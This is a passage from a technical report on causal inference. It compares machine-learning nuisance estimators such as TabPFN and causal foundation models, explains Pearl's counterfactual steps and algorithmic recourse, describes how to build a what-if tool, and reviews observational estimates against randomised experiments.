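| Linear and logistic regression | 0.9% | 96% | 30.2% | 5% |

The ensemble combined ten models of three types and had been among the best performers in earlier work on the same simulation. With 5,000 cases in the complex scenario, TabPFN's bias fell below 2%, while three ensembles still had biases of 8% to 10%. Coverage for the conventional methods tended to worsen as the sample grew, because their bias fell more slowly than their standard errors.

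Analysts often check whether weighting by the propensity score makes the treated and untreated groups similar on the recorded variables. The regressions, which were the worst method, passed this check in the complex scenario even though the groups still differed on the true confounders.

The foundation models also failed in some cases, mostly without cross-fitting. With 200 cases in the simple scenario, TabPFN's coverage was 66%. The network had largely memorised who received the treatment. Its propensity scores separated treated from untreated cases with an AUC of at least 0.95 on the cases it was given, but only about 0.7 on held-out cases. Cross-fitting raised coverage by 27.5 percentage points in the simple scenario and 41.5 in the complex one.

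The problem also occurred in a second set of simulations, which used 1,000 cases at a time from a real study of pregnancies and had many more background variables. Without cross-fitting, TabPFN separated the two groups almost perfectly and gave propensity scores close to 0 or 1. TMLE's coverage for the average effect was 58%, compared with 85% for augmented inverse probability weighting. With cross-fitting, TabPFN gave the most accurate TMLE estimates of the average effect in all 35 settings that Weckstein and colleagues tested.

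### How the two studies fit together

Accurate nuisance functions are still important despite Cao's results. The additive model had the lowest average errors of the four methods, but they were still large enough to do harm, almost all of which came from a term missing from both functions. More data would not have supplied that term. Similarly, in Weckstein and colleagues' complex scenario, neither the treatment regression nor the outcome regression could take the right shape.

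TabPFN and Mitra don't assume a fixed form of equation, so their estimates of both nuisance functions can improve as the sample grows. When both errors are small, their product is small even if they are strongly correlated, so accuracy helps most when it brings both errors close to zero. A slightly lower average error is weak evidence that one method will estimate the effect better than another when one of them can't represent something that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

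The studies also agree that cross-fitting is useful, because Cao's boosted trees and the foundation models both gave misleading residuals or propensity scores for cases in their own training data. However, with 1,200 cases in the simple scenario, cross-fitting made TabPFN's intervals wider than necessary.

Researchers can't easily know in advance which nuisance function a model will estimate better. In the simulations by Mourao and colleagues, TabPFN did better when they used it only to predict treatment and weight the patients, with average errors of 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points. In Weckstein and colleagues' second set of simulations, weighting alone was the worst approach, with a bias of about 7% for TabPFN compared with about 1% for the outcome model alone. A doubly robust estimator offers some protection in either case.

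### Models trained to return effects

TabPFN predicts outcomes, and the analyst has to turn its predictions into an effect. Since 2025, researchers have also trained networks to return effects directly. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe the training as a repeated exercise with simulated data:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random.
2. Generate a table of ordinary observations from it.
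3. Intervene on the treatment in the same causal model and record the true result.
4. Give the network only the table from step 2 and train it to predict the result from step 3.

After training on millions of such examples, the network can estimate an effect from a new table in seconds. The user doesn't have to choose an estimator or train nuisance models, but the simulated causal models already contain assumptions about how the user's data arose. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), the existing networks differ mainly in the causal structures they assume.

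CausalPFN was trained only on simulated worlds where adjusting for the recorded background variables removes all confounding, every kind of case has some chance of each treatment, one case's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and the treatment has a single well-defined version. Its estimates approach the true values as the dataset grows only if the data and these assumptions together determine the answer.

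Do-PFN's training worlds include hidden confounders, and its developers intend its predictions to be more uncertain when the data can't determine the effect. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced CausalFM, which has separate versions for back-door adjustment and two other strategies, so the user has to choose which assumptions to make.

Training cannot remove the need for such a choice. In the earlier example with identical joint distributions, the total effect was 0.3 if the third variable was a confounder and 0.46 if it was a mediator. A network that receives only the table must give the same answer in both cases. If its training worlds contained only confounders, it would tend towards 0.3, even when 0.46 is correct.

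Stith and colleagues compared the three networks on data based on a well-known study of job training, with simulated outcomes and no hidden confounding. In two versions of the data, CausalPFN's estimates of the average effect were off by 17% and 24%. Do-PFN's errors were 88% and 89%, and CausalFM's were 94% and 95%, because both networks shrank the effect almost to zero. A conventional method with separate, carefully tuned models for treated and untreated people had errors of 28% and 4%. It took about half an hour on an ordinary processor, compared with 18 seconds for CausalPFN. (Cresswell also helped to develop CausalPFN.)

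CausalPFN did worse in the medical simulations by Mourao and colleagues. With 1,000 patients, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 54% of the time in one scenario and 68% in the other. After they re-centred the intervals to remove bias, coverage rose to only 84% and 74%, so the intervals were also too narrow. Stith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether these tests included CausalPFN's calibration step, which adjusts the width of its intervals.

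The simulated worlds used to train a network may act as a form of regularisation. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, examined the worlds used for TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. In most of them, the true effect was close to the raw difference between treated and untreated cases. A network trained on such examples is biased towards the raw difference and may adjust too little when confounding is strong, even if every confounder is in the table. This bias can shrink as the table grows, but possibly too slowly for the network's intervals to be reliable.

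To fix this, Melnychuk and colleagues add the correction term from the doubly robust formula to the network's estimate. In simulations with strong confounding, this generally brought the uncertainty estimates closer to those of a standard doubly robust estimator. The improvement was smaller in larger samples, where TabPFN's propensity scores were not accurate enough near 0 and 1. They consider the current networks mainly useful for medium-sized datasets.

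Some newer networks let users state more of what they know. Stith and colleagues describe one that accepts partial information about which variables cause which others, and another, TabPFN-CFM, that accepts a complete causal graph. A third, IV-ICL, allows for hidden confounders if the table includes a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden causes with either. It returns a range of possible effects because the data may not determine a single value.

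## Counterfactual questions about a single case

Double machine learning and doubly robust estimators give an effect averaged over many cases. A graduate who asks what they would have earned with richer parents is asking about one case, and their actual salary is evidence that a population average leaves out. If they earn more than most people with similar parents and schools, whatever explains the difference might also have raised their salary if their parents had been richer.

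### Pearl's three steps

Pearl calculates a counterfactual from a structural causal model in three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the case's noise terms from its observed values.
2. Replace the equation for the changed variable with its new value.
3. Recompute everything downstream, using the noise terms from step 1.

The income and funding example from Loftus and colleagues shows how this works. With the noise terms included, the equations are

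F = 2P³ + u and S = F − P² + v,

where P, F and S are again parental income, school funding and starting salary, and u and v cover everything else that affects funding and the salary. Both noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2.

Suppose that a graduate has P = 0.5, F = 0.45 and S = 0.3. Parental income alone would give funding of 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so u = 0.2. Income and funding together would give a salary of 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, so v = 0.1. Setting P to 1 and keeping both noise terms gives

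F = 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 and S = 2.2 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.3.

If everyone had P = 1, the average salary would be 1.0. This graduate would earn 0.3 more than that, because their school gets 0.2 more funding than parental income predicts and they earn 0.1 more than parental income and school funding predict.

If someone changes only P, a perfect predictor returns 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. Funding stays at its old level, and the predictor has no information about v. Adding v gives −0.45, which is what the graduate would have earned with richer parents and the same school funding.

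The graduate gains 1.0 from the change, exactly the average gain, because the noise in this model is added. The gain can differ between people if the noise enters in another way. For example, if F = 2P³w, where w averages 1, the graduate's w is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. At P = 1 their funding would then be 3.6 and their salary 2.7, although the population average would still be 1.0. Data could distinguish the two versions, because multiplied noise makes funding vary much more among schools with rich parents.

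### When experiments cannot settle the matter

Two models can agree on all possible data but give different counterfactuals. Let X be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, let Y be 1 for patients who recover, and let U be an unrecorded fair coin flip, also 0 or 1. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) compares the model Y = U with the model Y = X xor U, in which Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

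| U | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | Y = X xor U, untreated | Y = X xor U, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, half of treated patients recover, and so do half of untreated patients. A randomised trial of any size would therefore find an average effect of zero. But an untreated patient who recovered must have U = 1. With treatment, this patient would still have recovered if Y = U, but not if Y = X xor U.

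Emadi extends the example to m independent pairs of variables, each of which may follow either model. The results of every possible intervention are then compatible with 2<sup>m</sup> different sets of counterfactual answers, and more experiments of this kind do not reduce that number.

Pearl's book *Causality* contains a similar example about betting on a coin, retold in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In one game, the player wins by guessing the toss correctly. In the other, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Every guess is equally likely to win in both games, but a winner who had guessed differently would have lost the first game and still won the second. Anyone who also recorded how the coin landed could tell the games apart. Measuring more of what the noise term contains can therefore help, but some noise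 usually remains.

Knowing the causal graph would not be enough to answer a counterfactual question about one graduate. In the salary example, suppose that funding is 2P³ + u when P is below 0.75 and 2P³ − u otherwise. This could happen if a government favoured some districts when their families were poor and others when their families were rich. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, the graph, the data and the results of every intervention would look the same as before. But the graduate's funding at P = 1 would be 1.8 instead of 2.2, and their salary would be 0.9 instead of 1.3.

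### Assumptions and bounds

To get a single answer, an analyst must assume something about how the noise works, for example that it is added in the same way at every level of income. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) sets out what the structural approach requires, using the example of Juanita, who took the drug Lipitor and has diabetes. Her drug use and a background variable U must together fully determine whether she has diabetes. The same equation must hold whether she chose the drug or someone assigned it to her, and U must have the same value in the real and imagined worlds. U would have to include every other pre-existing quantity that matters, which is hard even to conceive of.

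Analysts who don't want to make such assumptions can calculate bounds. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, there are four types of patient: those who recover either way, those who never recover, those who recover only with treatment and those who recover only without it. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes the models that fit the data as a family in which one number can take any value in an interval.

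Suppose that 70% of patients in a large trial recover with treatment and 50% without it. If a is the share who recover either way, h the share whom the treatment helps and k the share whom it harms, then

a + h = 0.7 and a + k = 0.5.

The difference h − k must be 0.2, but h could be anything from 0.2 (if the treatment harms nobody) to 0.5 (if it harms 30%). For a treated patient who recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without treatment is h/0.7, which is between 29% and 71%. If the analyst can assume the treatment never prevents a recovery, the answer is 29%. In the coin example, the same calculation gives bounds of 0% and 100%, so the trial provides no information about the individual.

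### Counterfactual explanations

In machine learning, a *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change to a model's inputs that would flip its decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its model would have approved the loan if their account balance had been $5,000 higher. If x is the applicant's data and h is the model's decision, the search is to

minimise dist(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x),

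where dist measures the size of the change. Some versions also require x′ to be plausible.

The search uses no causal model and infers no noise terms, so its result is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, suggest calling such explanations "contrastive" instead. They consider these explanations useful for checking a model's fairness and robustness, but warn against treating them as advice. Someone who wants a different outcome needs *algorithmic recourse*, meaning actions that would change the model's decision.

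In their main example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. The bank's model approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000,

and the applicant reaches only $200,000. Changing one input at a time, they would need either $5,000 more in the bank or a salary $25,000 higher. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a rise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to the balance. The total would then be 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, and a rise of $10,000 is enough.

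Advice based on a model's predictions can fail if it ignores how changing one feature affects others. A model might predict a better rice harvest at a higher altitude, but moving the paddy 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1 °C, which could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation generally produces the intended inputs only if the changed features don't affect others.

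They therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. For each possible action, they use Pearl's three steps to work out the applicant's new features, then check the model's decision. They tried this on 50 people from a German bank's data whom a model had rated as credit risks. Actions taken from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. Following the explanation, one 32-year-old man would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period by two months.

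These reductions depend on how the researchers measured the size of an action, which was to add up its changes as fractions of each feature's range, and on causal equations they fitted by linear regression. The direction of the result is unsurprising, because the smallest action that works can't be larger than any other action that works.

### Recourse when the equations are unknown

In practice, nobody knows the true equations. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen et al., 2020), proves that no amount of observational or experimental data can generally guarantee recourse without them. The exception is an action that affects no other feature. The proof uses two models that, like the coin models, agree on all data and all interventions but predict different features for the same person after the same action.

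They propose two methods that make success likely instead. One assumes that the noise is additive and normally distributed, averages over many possible equations that fit the data, and recommends only actions that clear the decision threshold by a safety margin. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average result of an action among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action doesn't affect. For the graduate with P = 0.5, this method would predict a salary of 1.75 if someone raised school funding to 2, while the three steps give 1.85. For a change in parental income, no features are left to match on, so the method would predict the population average for everyone.

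The table shows how often the recommended actions worked in simulations with known equations. The first three columns use models with three features, and the last uses a loan model with seven features and a logistic regression as the classifier.

| Method | Linear equations | Non-linear equations, additive noise | Non-additive noise | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% |
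| Kernel regression | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Average over similar people | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% |

The two regressions use a single set of fitted equations and no safety margin. They probably did badly on the loan model because the action requiring the least effort takes an applicant only just past the threshold, so a small error in the equations leaves them below it. The safer recommendations required more effort. In the loan model, the average effort was 15.8 with the true equations, 18.0 when averaging over many equations and 23.7 when averaging over similar people. All the methods had the correct causal graph and no hidden confounders, which real lenders can't take for granted.

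The choice between the two approaches also depends on what the noise represents. If the noise is a lasting trait of the applicant, inferring it and keeping it fixed makes sense. If it reflects circumstances that may change before the next application, Karimi and colleagues consider averaging over similar people more appropriate.

### Changing the decision or the outcome

An action can reverse a model's decision without improving the outcome the model is supposed to predict. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call the reversal *acceptance* and a real change in the outcome for the better *improvement*. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who are likely to have Covid. A visitor could get in by taking cough drops to suppress a symptom but would be just as likely to be infected, whereas vaccination would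 lower the risk of infection.

If Ŷ is the model's decision, Y is the real outcome and a is an action, then earlier methods of causal recourse require a high value of

P(Ŷ = 1 | x, do(a)),

while König and colleagues require a high value of

P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)).

Their method therefore recommends only actions that change causes of the outcome. Another solution would be to make the model rely less on features that people can manipulate, but this can reduce its accuracy, since symptoms are good predictors of infection.

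In three of the four simulated datasets, an effect of the outcome was easy to manipulate, and counterfactual explanations and the earlier causal method produced almost no improvement. In a hiring example, both recommended that every applicant polish their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for instance by adding contributions. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which takes more effort. In the fourth dataset, all features were causes of the outcome, and the earlier causal method led to improvement about half the time, as expected with a decision threshold of 0.5.

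Improvement also makes acceptance likely if the model predicts accurately after the action. Suppose that the probability of improvement is γ, which is then also the average predicted score, and that the model accepts anyone with a score above t. Accepted people have scores of at most 1 and rejected people have scores of at most t. If η is the share accepted, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, so

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

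With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% are accepted.

The method needs at least a correct causal graph that includes the outcome, which the simulations supplied. It also does not help people who want to contest a decision. If a model predicts a high Covid risk for someone because of their country of origin, an ordinary counterfactual explanation would reveal this, whereas advice to get vaccinated would hide it. König and colleagues therefore suggest providing both the explanation and the advice.

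### Recourse after the model is retrained

Recommendations can also stop working because people follow them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) returns to the hiring example. If many applicants use software to generate daily activity on GitHub, that activity no longer indicates skill. Once the company retrains its model on the new applications, the model gives the activity less weight and may reject the people who followed the advice.

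The researchers tested this in simulations, including one based on real data about college grades. In that setting, acceptance fell by nearly 80% after retraining for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or the earlier causal method. For those who had followed improvement-focused advice, it did not change in any setting. The researchers designed the simulations so that manipulating an effect was always the easier option, so these results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

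Acting on a cause does not always prevent the problem. In one of the paper's examples, half the applicants have a degree. Applicants also differ in autonomy, which is unrecorded and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and only the qualified ones are active on GitHub. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and all of them are active. The model accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects inactive applicants without one.

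If the rejected applicants all get degrees, only the 18% or so with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. On paper, the new degree holders look the same as other applicants with degrees. If they make up a fifth of the data when the company retrains its model, the qualified share of all applicants with degrees falls to about 43%, and the model rejects everyone with a degree. A method that used the three steps and required a high probability of improvement would not have recommended the degree to these applicants.

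König and colleagues prove that advice to act only on causes remains valid if the noise is redrawn before people reapply, or if the features always reveal the same information about the noise, as they do in linear models with additive noise. Both results assume no hidden confounders.

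## Building and testing a what-if tool

Many of the errors described above come from decisions that people make outside the model, such as which inputs to vary and which to hold fixed. The builder of a what-if tool can avoid many of them by making these decisions openly and in order. The 2022 framework by Chen and colleagues for energy-efficient building design covers several of the steps. Its example uses 1,000 buildings simulated in EnergyPlus for Munich's climate to study how larger windows or higher floors would change a building's heating load.

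### Stating the change

The tool's builder first writes down what someone would do, what could change as a result and what would stay the same. This step requires someone who knows the decision, but it doesn't require data. For example, "larger windows" is too vague because a designer could cut larger openings in the same walls, or could lengthen the building and keep the same share of glass, which also adds wall. A model with window area as a feature returns the same number for both. The builder should also state whether the question is about an average or one particular building, because a single case requires Pearl's three steps.

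### Free choices and derived quantities

Next, the tool's builder separates the choices someone makes freely from the quantities that follow from them. The tool samples only the free choices and calculates the rest. In the Munich simulations, the ground-floor area ranged from 250 to 800 m², the floor height from 3 to 4 m and the number of floors from two to five. The tool can calculate the volume from these.

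This step fails if the list of free choices is incomplete. For instance, the same three numbers don't determine façade area. A building with a 300 m² ground floor and three floors, each 3 m high, has a perimeter of about 69 m and 624 m² of façade if its plan is square, but a perimeter of 80 m and 720 m² of façade if its plan is 10 by 30 m. The shape of the plan therefore has to be another free choice.

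### Dependence that no formula explains

Some inputs are related even though no formula links them. Offices with more people tend to have more computers, so occupancy and the heat from equipment rise together. Two standard methods can reproduce such a relationship while keeping each input's distribution.

Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published the first in 1982. It reorders values that someone has already drawn:

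1. Draw N values of each input from its own distribution, for instance with a Latin hypercube.
2. Make a separate table of N rows of normally distributed scores, with one column per input and the desired correlations between columns.
3. Reorder each input's values to match the ranks in its column of scores, so that the lowest value goes in the row with the lowest score, and so on.

For two inputs, the columns of scores can be z<sub>1</sub> and ρz<sub>1</sub> + √(1 − ρ²) z<sub>2</sub>, where z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are independent and ρ is the desired correlation. After the reordering, the inputs have the same *rank correlation* (the correlation between their positions in sorted order) as the scores. The reordering changes no values, so a Latin hypercube still covers each input's range evenly.

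In the seven-run table of floor areas and volumes from earlier in the report, five of the seven buildings were impossible. Reordering the volumes to match the ranks of the areas exactly gives all seven buildings floor heights between 3.5 and 4.3 m. But swapping the volumes of the second- and third-smallest buildings then gives them floor heights of 5.4 and 2.4 m, and the rank correlation is still 0.96. A rank correlation makes impossible combinations rarer but can't enforce a formula, so the derived quantities have to be handled before any rank correlations are imposed.

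The second method uses a *copula*, which describes how inputs depend on one another separately from their individual distributions. Formally, it is the function C in

F(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>d</sub>) = C(F<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>), …, F<sub>d</sub>(x<sub>d</sub>)),

where F is the probability that every input is at or below its given value, and F<sub>j</sub> is the same probability for input j alone. To sample from a Gaussian copula, the builder draws correlated normal scores z<sub>j</sub>, converts each to a percentile u<sub>j</sub> = Φ(z<sub>j</sub>) with the normal distribution function Φ, and looks up the input value at that percentile, x<sub>j</sub> = F<sub>j</sub><sup>−1</sup>(u<sub>j</sub>).

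Suppose the scores for occupancy and equipment heat have a correlation of 0.8. An office at the 84th percentile for occupancy has an occupancy score of 1. Its equipment heat score then follows a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so about two-thirds of such offices fall between the 58th and 92nd percentiles for equipment heat.

Iman and Conover's method suits a fixed batch of simulator runs, while a copula defines a whole distribution that the tool can keep drawing from. Both need realistic correlations, which usually have to come from records of real buildings, and both fail if one number per pair of inputs doesn't capture the relationship. For example, a U-shaped relationship can have a rank correlation of zero, and a Gaussian copula understates how often some inputs reach extreme values together. With plenty of real records, the tool's builder can draw whole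 records instead, which preserves every relationship but produces no new combinations.

Neither method identifies which input causes which. If a user raises the occupancy and the tool redraws the equipment heat from the copula, the answer reflects an association rather than a causal effect. The dependent sample should therefore supply only the starting cases, and a causal graph should determine how they change when the user alters an input.

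### Learning a causal graph from data

Engineers can often draw the graph from physics. When they can't, they can use an algorithm to find a candidate. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> graphs, too many to compare, so greedy equivalence search (the algorithm from the insulation study) builds one in small steps. It starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the addition that most improves a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. When no addition improves the score, it removes arrows in the same way.

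Some causal directions can't be determined however much data there is. The chain floor area → volume → heating load and its reverse both imply that floor area carries no further information about the heating load once the volume is known. The algorithm returns all the graphs that fit equally well, with an unoriented line wherever their arrows point in different directions. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that further assumptions can determine the direction in some cases where independence patterns can't. Greedy search also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones.

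In the Munich simulations, Chen and colleagues judged most of the learned graph to be correct. For example, it showed floor area, floor height and number of floors affecting volume, wall area and window area, and the insulation of internal walls and floors having no effect on heating. But the algorithm could not determine the direction of the link between external wall area and window area. Chen and colleagues deleted this link by hand, arguing that the building's dimensions and its window-to-wall ratio determine both areas.

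This correction is doubtful. The dimensions and the ratio were already in the data, so the algorithm should not have needed an extra line to account for them. A likelier explanation is the shape of the plan. The simulated buildings had random shapes, and a longer perimeter gives a building both more wall and more window. The listed features don't include the perimeter, which would make it a hidden common cause, and deleting the line removes the only sign of it from the graph. (Exact formulas between features can also confuse such algorithms.)

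### Choosing what to adjust for

Once the builder has a graph, they look for measured variables that satisfy the back-door criterion. If an important confounder wasn't measured, the remaining options are to run an experiment, find another source of evidence or report a range of answers.

Chen and colleagues recommend adjusting for ground-floor area, floor height, number of floors and window-to-wall ratio when estimating the effect of window area. They interpret this as comparing buildings with the same volume and ratio but different façade areas. In that comparison, buildings with more window area also have more solid wall. At a ratio of 30%, a building with 600 m² of façade has 180 m² of window and 420 m² of wall, while one with 700 m² of façade has 210 m² of window and 490 m² of wall. The apparent effect of the extra 30 m² of window therefore includes the heat lost through an extra 70 m²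 of wall.

Adjusting for wall area too would leave almost no variation in window area to learn from. The tool should instead change the ratio, hold the dimensions and shape fixed, and calculate both areas, because a designer who wants larger windows in the same building raises the ratio. For the first building, a ratio of 35% gives 210 m² of window and 390 m² of wall.

Floor height needs no adjustment, because nothing in the graph affects it. Chen and colleagues advise against adjusting for volume, wall area or window area, so that all three can change with the height. This gives the total effect, as they call it in one place, but they call it the direct effect in their recommendation. A direct effect would require holding the volume constant while the floor height increases, which is impossible if the floor area and the number of floors are also constant.

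### Propagating the change

A what-if tool can estimate the effect of changing a feature in two ways. It can recalculate every other feature the change affects and give the new values to a predictor. One predictor can then handle many questions, but errors in the equations for recalculating the features accumulate. Alternatively, the builder can leave the affected features out of the model and estimate the total effect directly. This avoids those equations but requires a separate model for each changed feature.

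Chen and colleagues used a linear regression for the second approach. They raised the floor height from 3 to 3.2 m in a three-storey building with a ground floor of 300 m², fixed a few other features and left the rest unknown. The estimated heating load rose by 207 kWh a year on average. EnergyPlus gave a rise of 218.5 kWh with 200 runs at each height, so the estimate was about 5% too low.

They also tried boosted trees, which predicted the heating load well (R² of 0.92) but gave the wrong range of answers to the what-if question. For this test, they drew the trees' unknown inputs, including the external wall area, independently. In a square building, the greater floor height increases the façade area from about 624 to 665 m². But the trees received wall areas between 200 and 1,800 m², with the same distribution at both heights.

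The result clearly shows that independent sampling does harm, but not that a regression is better than boosted trees, which might have done as well with recalculated wall areas. The test was also easy, since floor height had no confounders and the correct answer came from the same simulator as the training data.

### Shifting a feature instead of setting it

Setting a feature to one value for everybody often requires cases that nobody would create. A *shift intervention* changes each case by a feasible amount δ from its own starting value. If the background variables C remove the confounding, the average outcome after the shift is

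(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> E[Y | X = x<sub>i</sub> + δ, C = c<sub>i</sub>].

Ordinary back-door adjustment would put the same x in place of x<sub>i</sub> + δ for every case.

Suppose windows take up 10% to 30% of the façade in a group of offices and 30% to 50% in an equally large group of schools. To estimate energy use with every building at 40%, we would need data on offices with 40% glass, and there are none. Raising each building's share by 5 percentage points mostly gives combinations of building type and window share that are in the data. If this adds 1 kWh per square metre in offices and 2 kWh in schools, the average increase is 1.5 kWh per square metre.

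The tool still needs a rule for buildings near the top of their range. If the shares are evenly spread within each group, a quarter of the buildings would exceed their group's maximum. Leaving those buildings unchanged reduces the average increase to about 1.1 kWh. Both figures are correct for different policies, so the tool has to show which rule it used.

Analysts can also estimate the result by giving each recorded case the weight

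p(x − δ | c) / p(x | c),

which compares how common its value x would be after the shift with how common it is now. The weights become erratic if δ is large compared with the spread of X among similar cases. The effect of a small shift also may not carry over to a large one.

### Refusing a query

Before answering, the tool should check both the original and the changed set of inputs in full, including the recalculated ones. It should reject combinations that break a formula or a physical limit, and give a warning for those that are possible but far from the training data. The builder has to choose the distance that triggers the warning. If 95% of training cases fall within that distance, the tool will flag one ordinary case in 20.

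Such a check can't detect a missing confounder, and it can pass queries that the model answers badly, as it did for the ships that reduced their speed. The builder therefore also needs to compare the tool's answers with measured effects.

### The job-training comparison

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether statistical methods could reproduce the result of a randomised experiment. The National Supported Work programme had given people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training and support, and had assigned places at random. In LaLonde's sample of men, the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $886. When he replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and applied the usual methods of the time, many of the estimates were large and negative.

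The survey groups were a poor match for the men in the experiment, who had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the surveys. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came much closer to the experimental result by using propensity scores and keeping only comparable people. They worked with a subset of the men whose earnings in 1974 were also known, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. The experimental benchmark depends on the subset, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists a third subset with an effect of $2,748.

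*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalysed Dehejia and Wahba's data with ten estimators, including double machine learning. With controls from the larger survey, the raw difference in earnings was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. After people without good matches were removed, the estimates varied less and centred on the experimental estimate for the remaining men, $1,911.

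The smaller survey gave less encouraging results. Before trimming, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After trimming, they were all negative, while the experimental result for the remaining men was $306. However, the adjusted estimates were too imprecise to rule out that value.

Imbens and Xu then ran a *placebo test*, which estimates an effect that must be zero. They used 1975 earnings as the outcome, which the later training could not have changed. The experimental estimates were close to zero, but every method that used survey controls found a large negative effect. This suggests that the groups differed in ways the other background variables did not capture, so the main estimates' agreement with the experiment may have been partly luck. It does not prove those estimates wrong, because they also adjust for 1975 earnings. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974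 earnings, most of the modern estimates were still negative.

The estimates for different kinds of people were wrong even where the average effect was right. In the untrimmed data with the larger survey, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. A what-if tool that gives each user a personal answer depends on estimates like these, which are harder to get right than the average.

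### Advertising experiments

One programme can't show how often such methods succeed, but advertising platforms run hundreds of experiments, which makes a broader test possible. Brett Gordon and co-authors first compared non-experimental estimates with the results of 15 Facebook experiments. They concluded that "even good data prove inadequate to yield reliable estimates of advertising effects", as quoted in *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019).

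In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments, chosen to represent the large experiments that US advertisers run on Facebook. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users. Facebook had randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the ad, or a control group, which could not. To imitate an ordinary campaign, the researchers ignored the control group and compared users in the test group who had seen the ad with those who had not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features using double machine learning or propensity score matching.

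The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of an action among people who saw it. The last column gives the median error of double machine learning in percentage points.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 |
| Intermediate, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 |
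| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four cases out of five, but its error was usually still large. A more accurate outcome model did not reliably reduce that error. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook uses rapid auctions to decide who sees an advertisement, and platforms typically don't store the details of each auction that an analyst would need to adjust for.

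### Newer comparisons with experiments

In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of devices and let other users turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, used the volunteers to estimate two effects that the experiment had also measured. They recovered the effect on a general measure of performance after removing the 32% of devices that had too few counterparts and tuning their models carefully. Models that predicted the treatment and the outcome better gave estimates closer to the experiment's, while the worst models did no better than a raw comparison.

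The same care did not help with the outcome the feature was designed to change. Its probability fell by 43% in the experiment, but by 54% in the best non-experimental estimates. The recorded features explained almost none of the variation in this outcome, so an important confounder was probably missing.

A common sensitivity check did not expose the error. It tests whether a plausible hidden confounder could reduce the effect to zero, and this effect was too strong for that. Young and Dillon advise also testing whether a confounder could reduce the effect to a value that matters for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment. If a change is worth making only when it reduces a problem by at least half, the estimate of 54% leads to the wrong choice here.

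The most favourable evidence so far again comes from job training. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) compared double machine learning with 37 randomised trials of 24 training and employment programmes. They used US tax records covering 327 million adults to predict what participants would have earned without the programme, based on five years of earnings and employment, their industry, demographics and neighbourhood. The outcome was average yearly earnings two to five years after enrolment.

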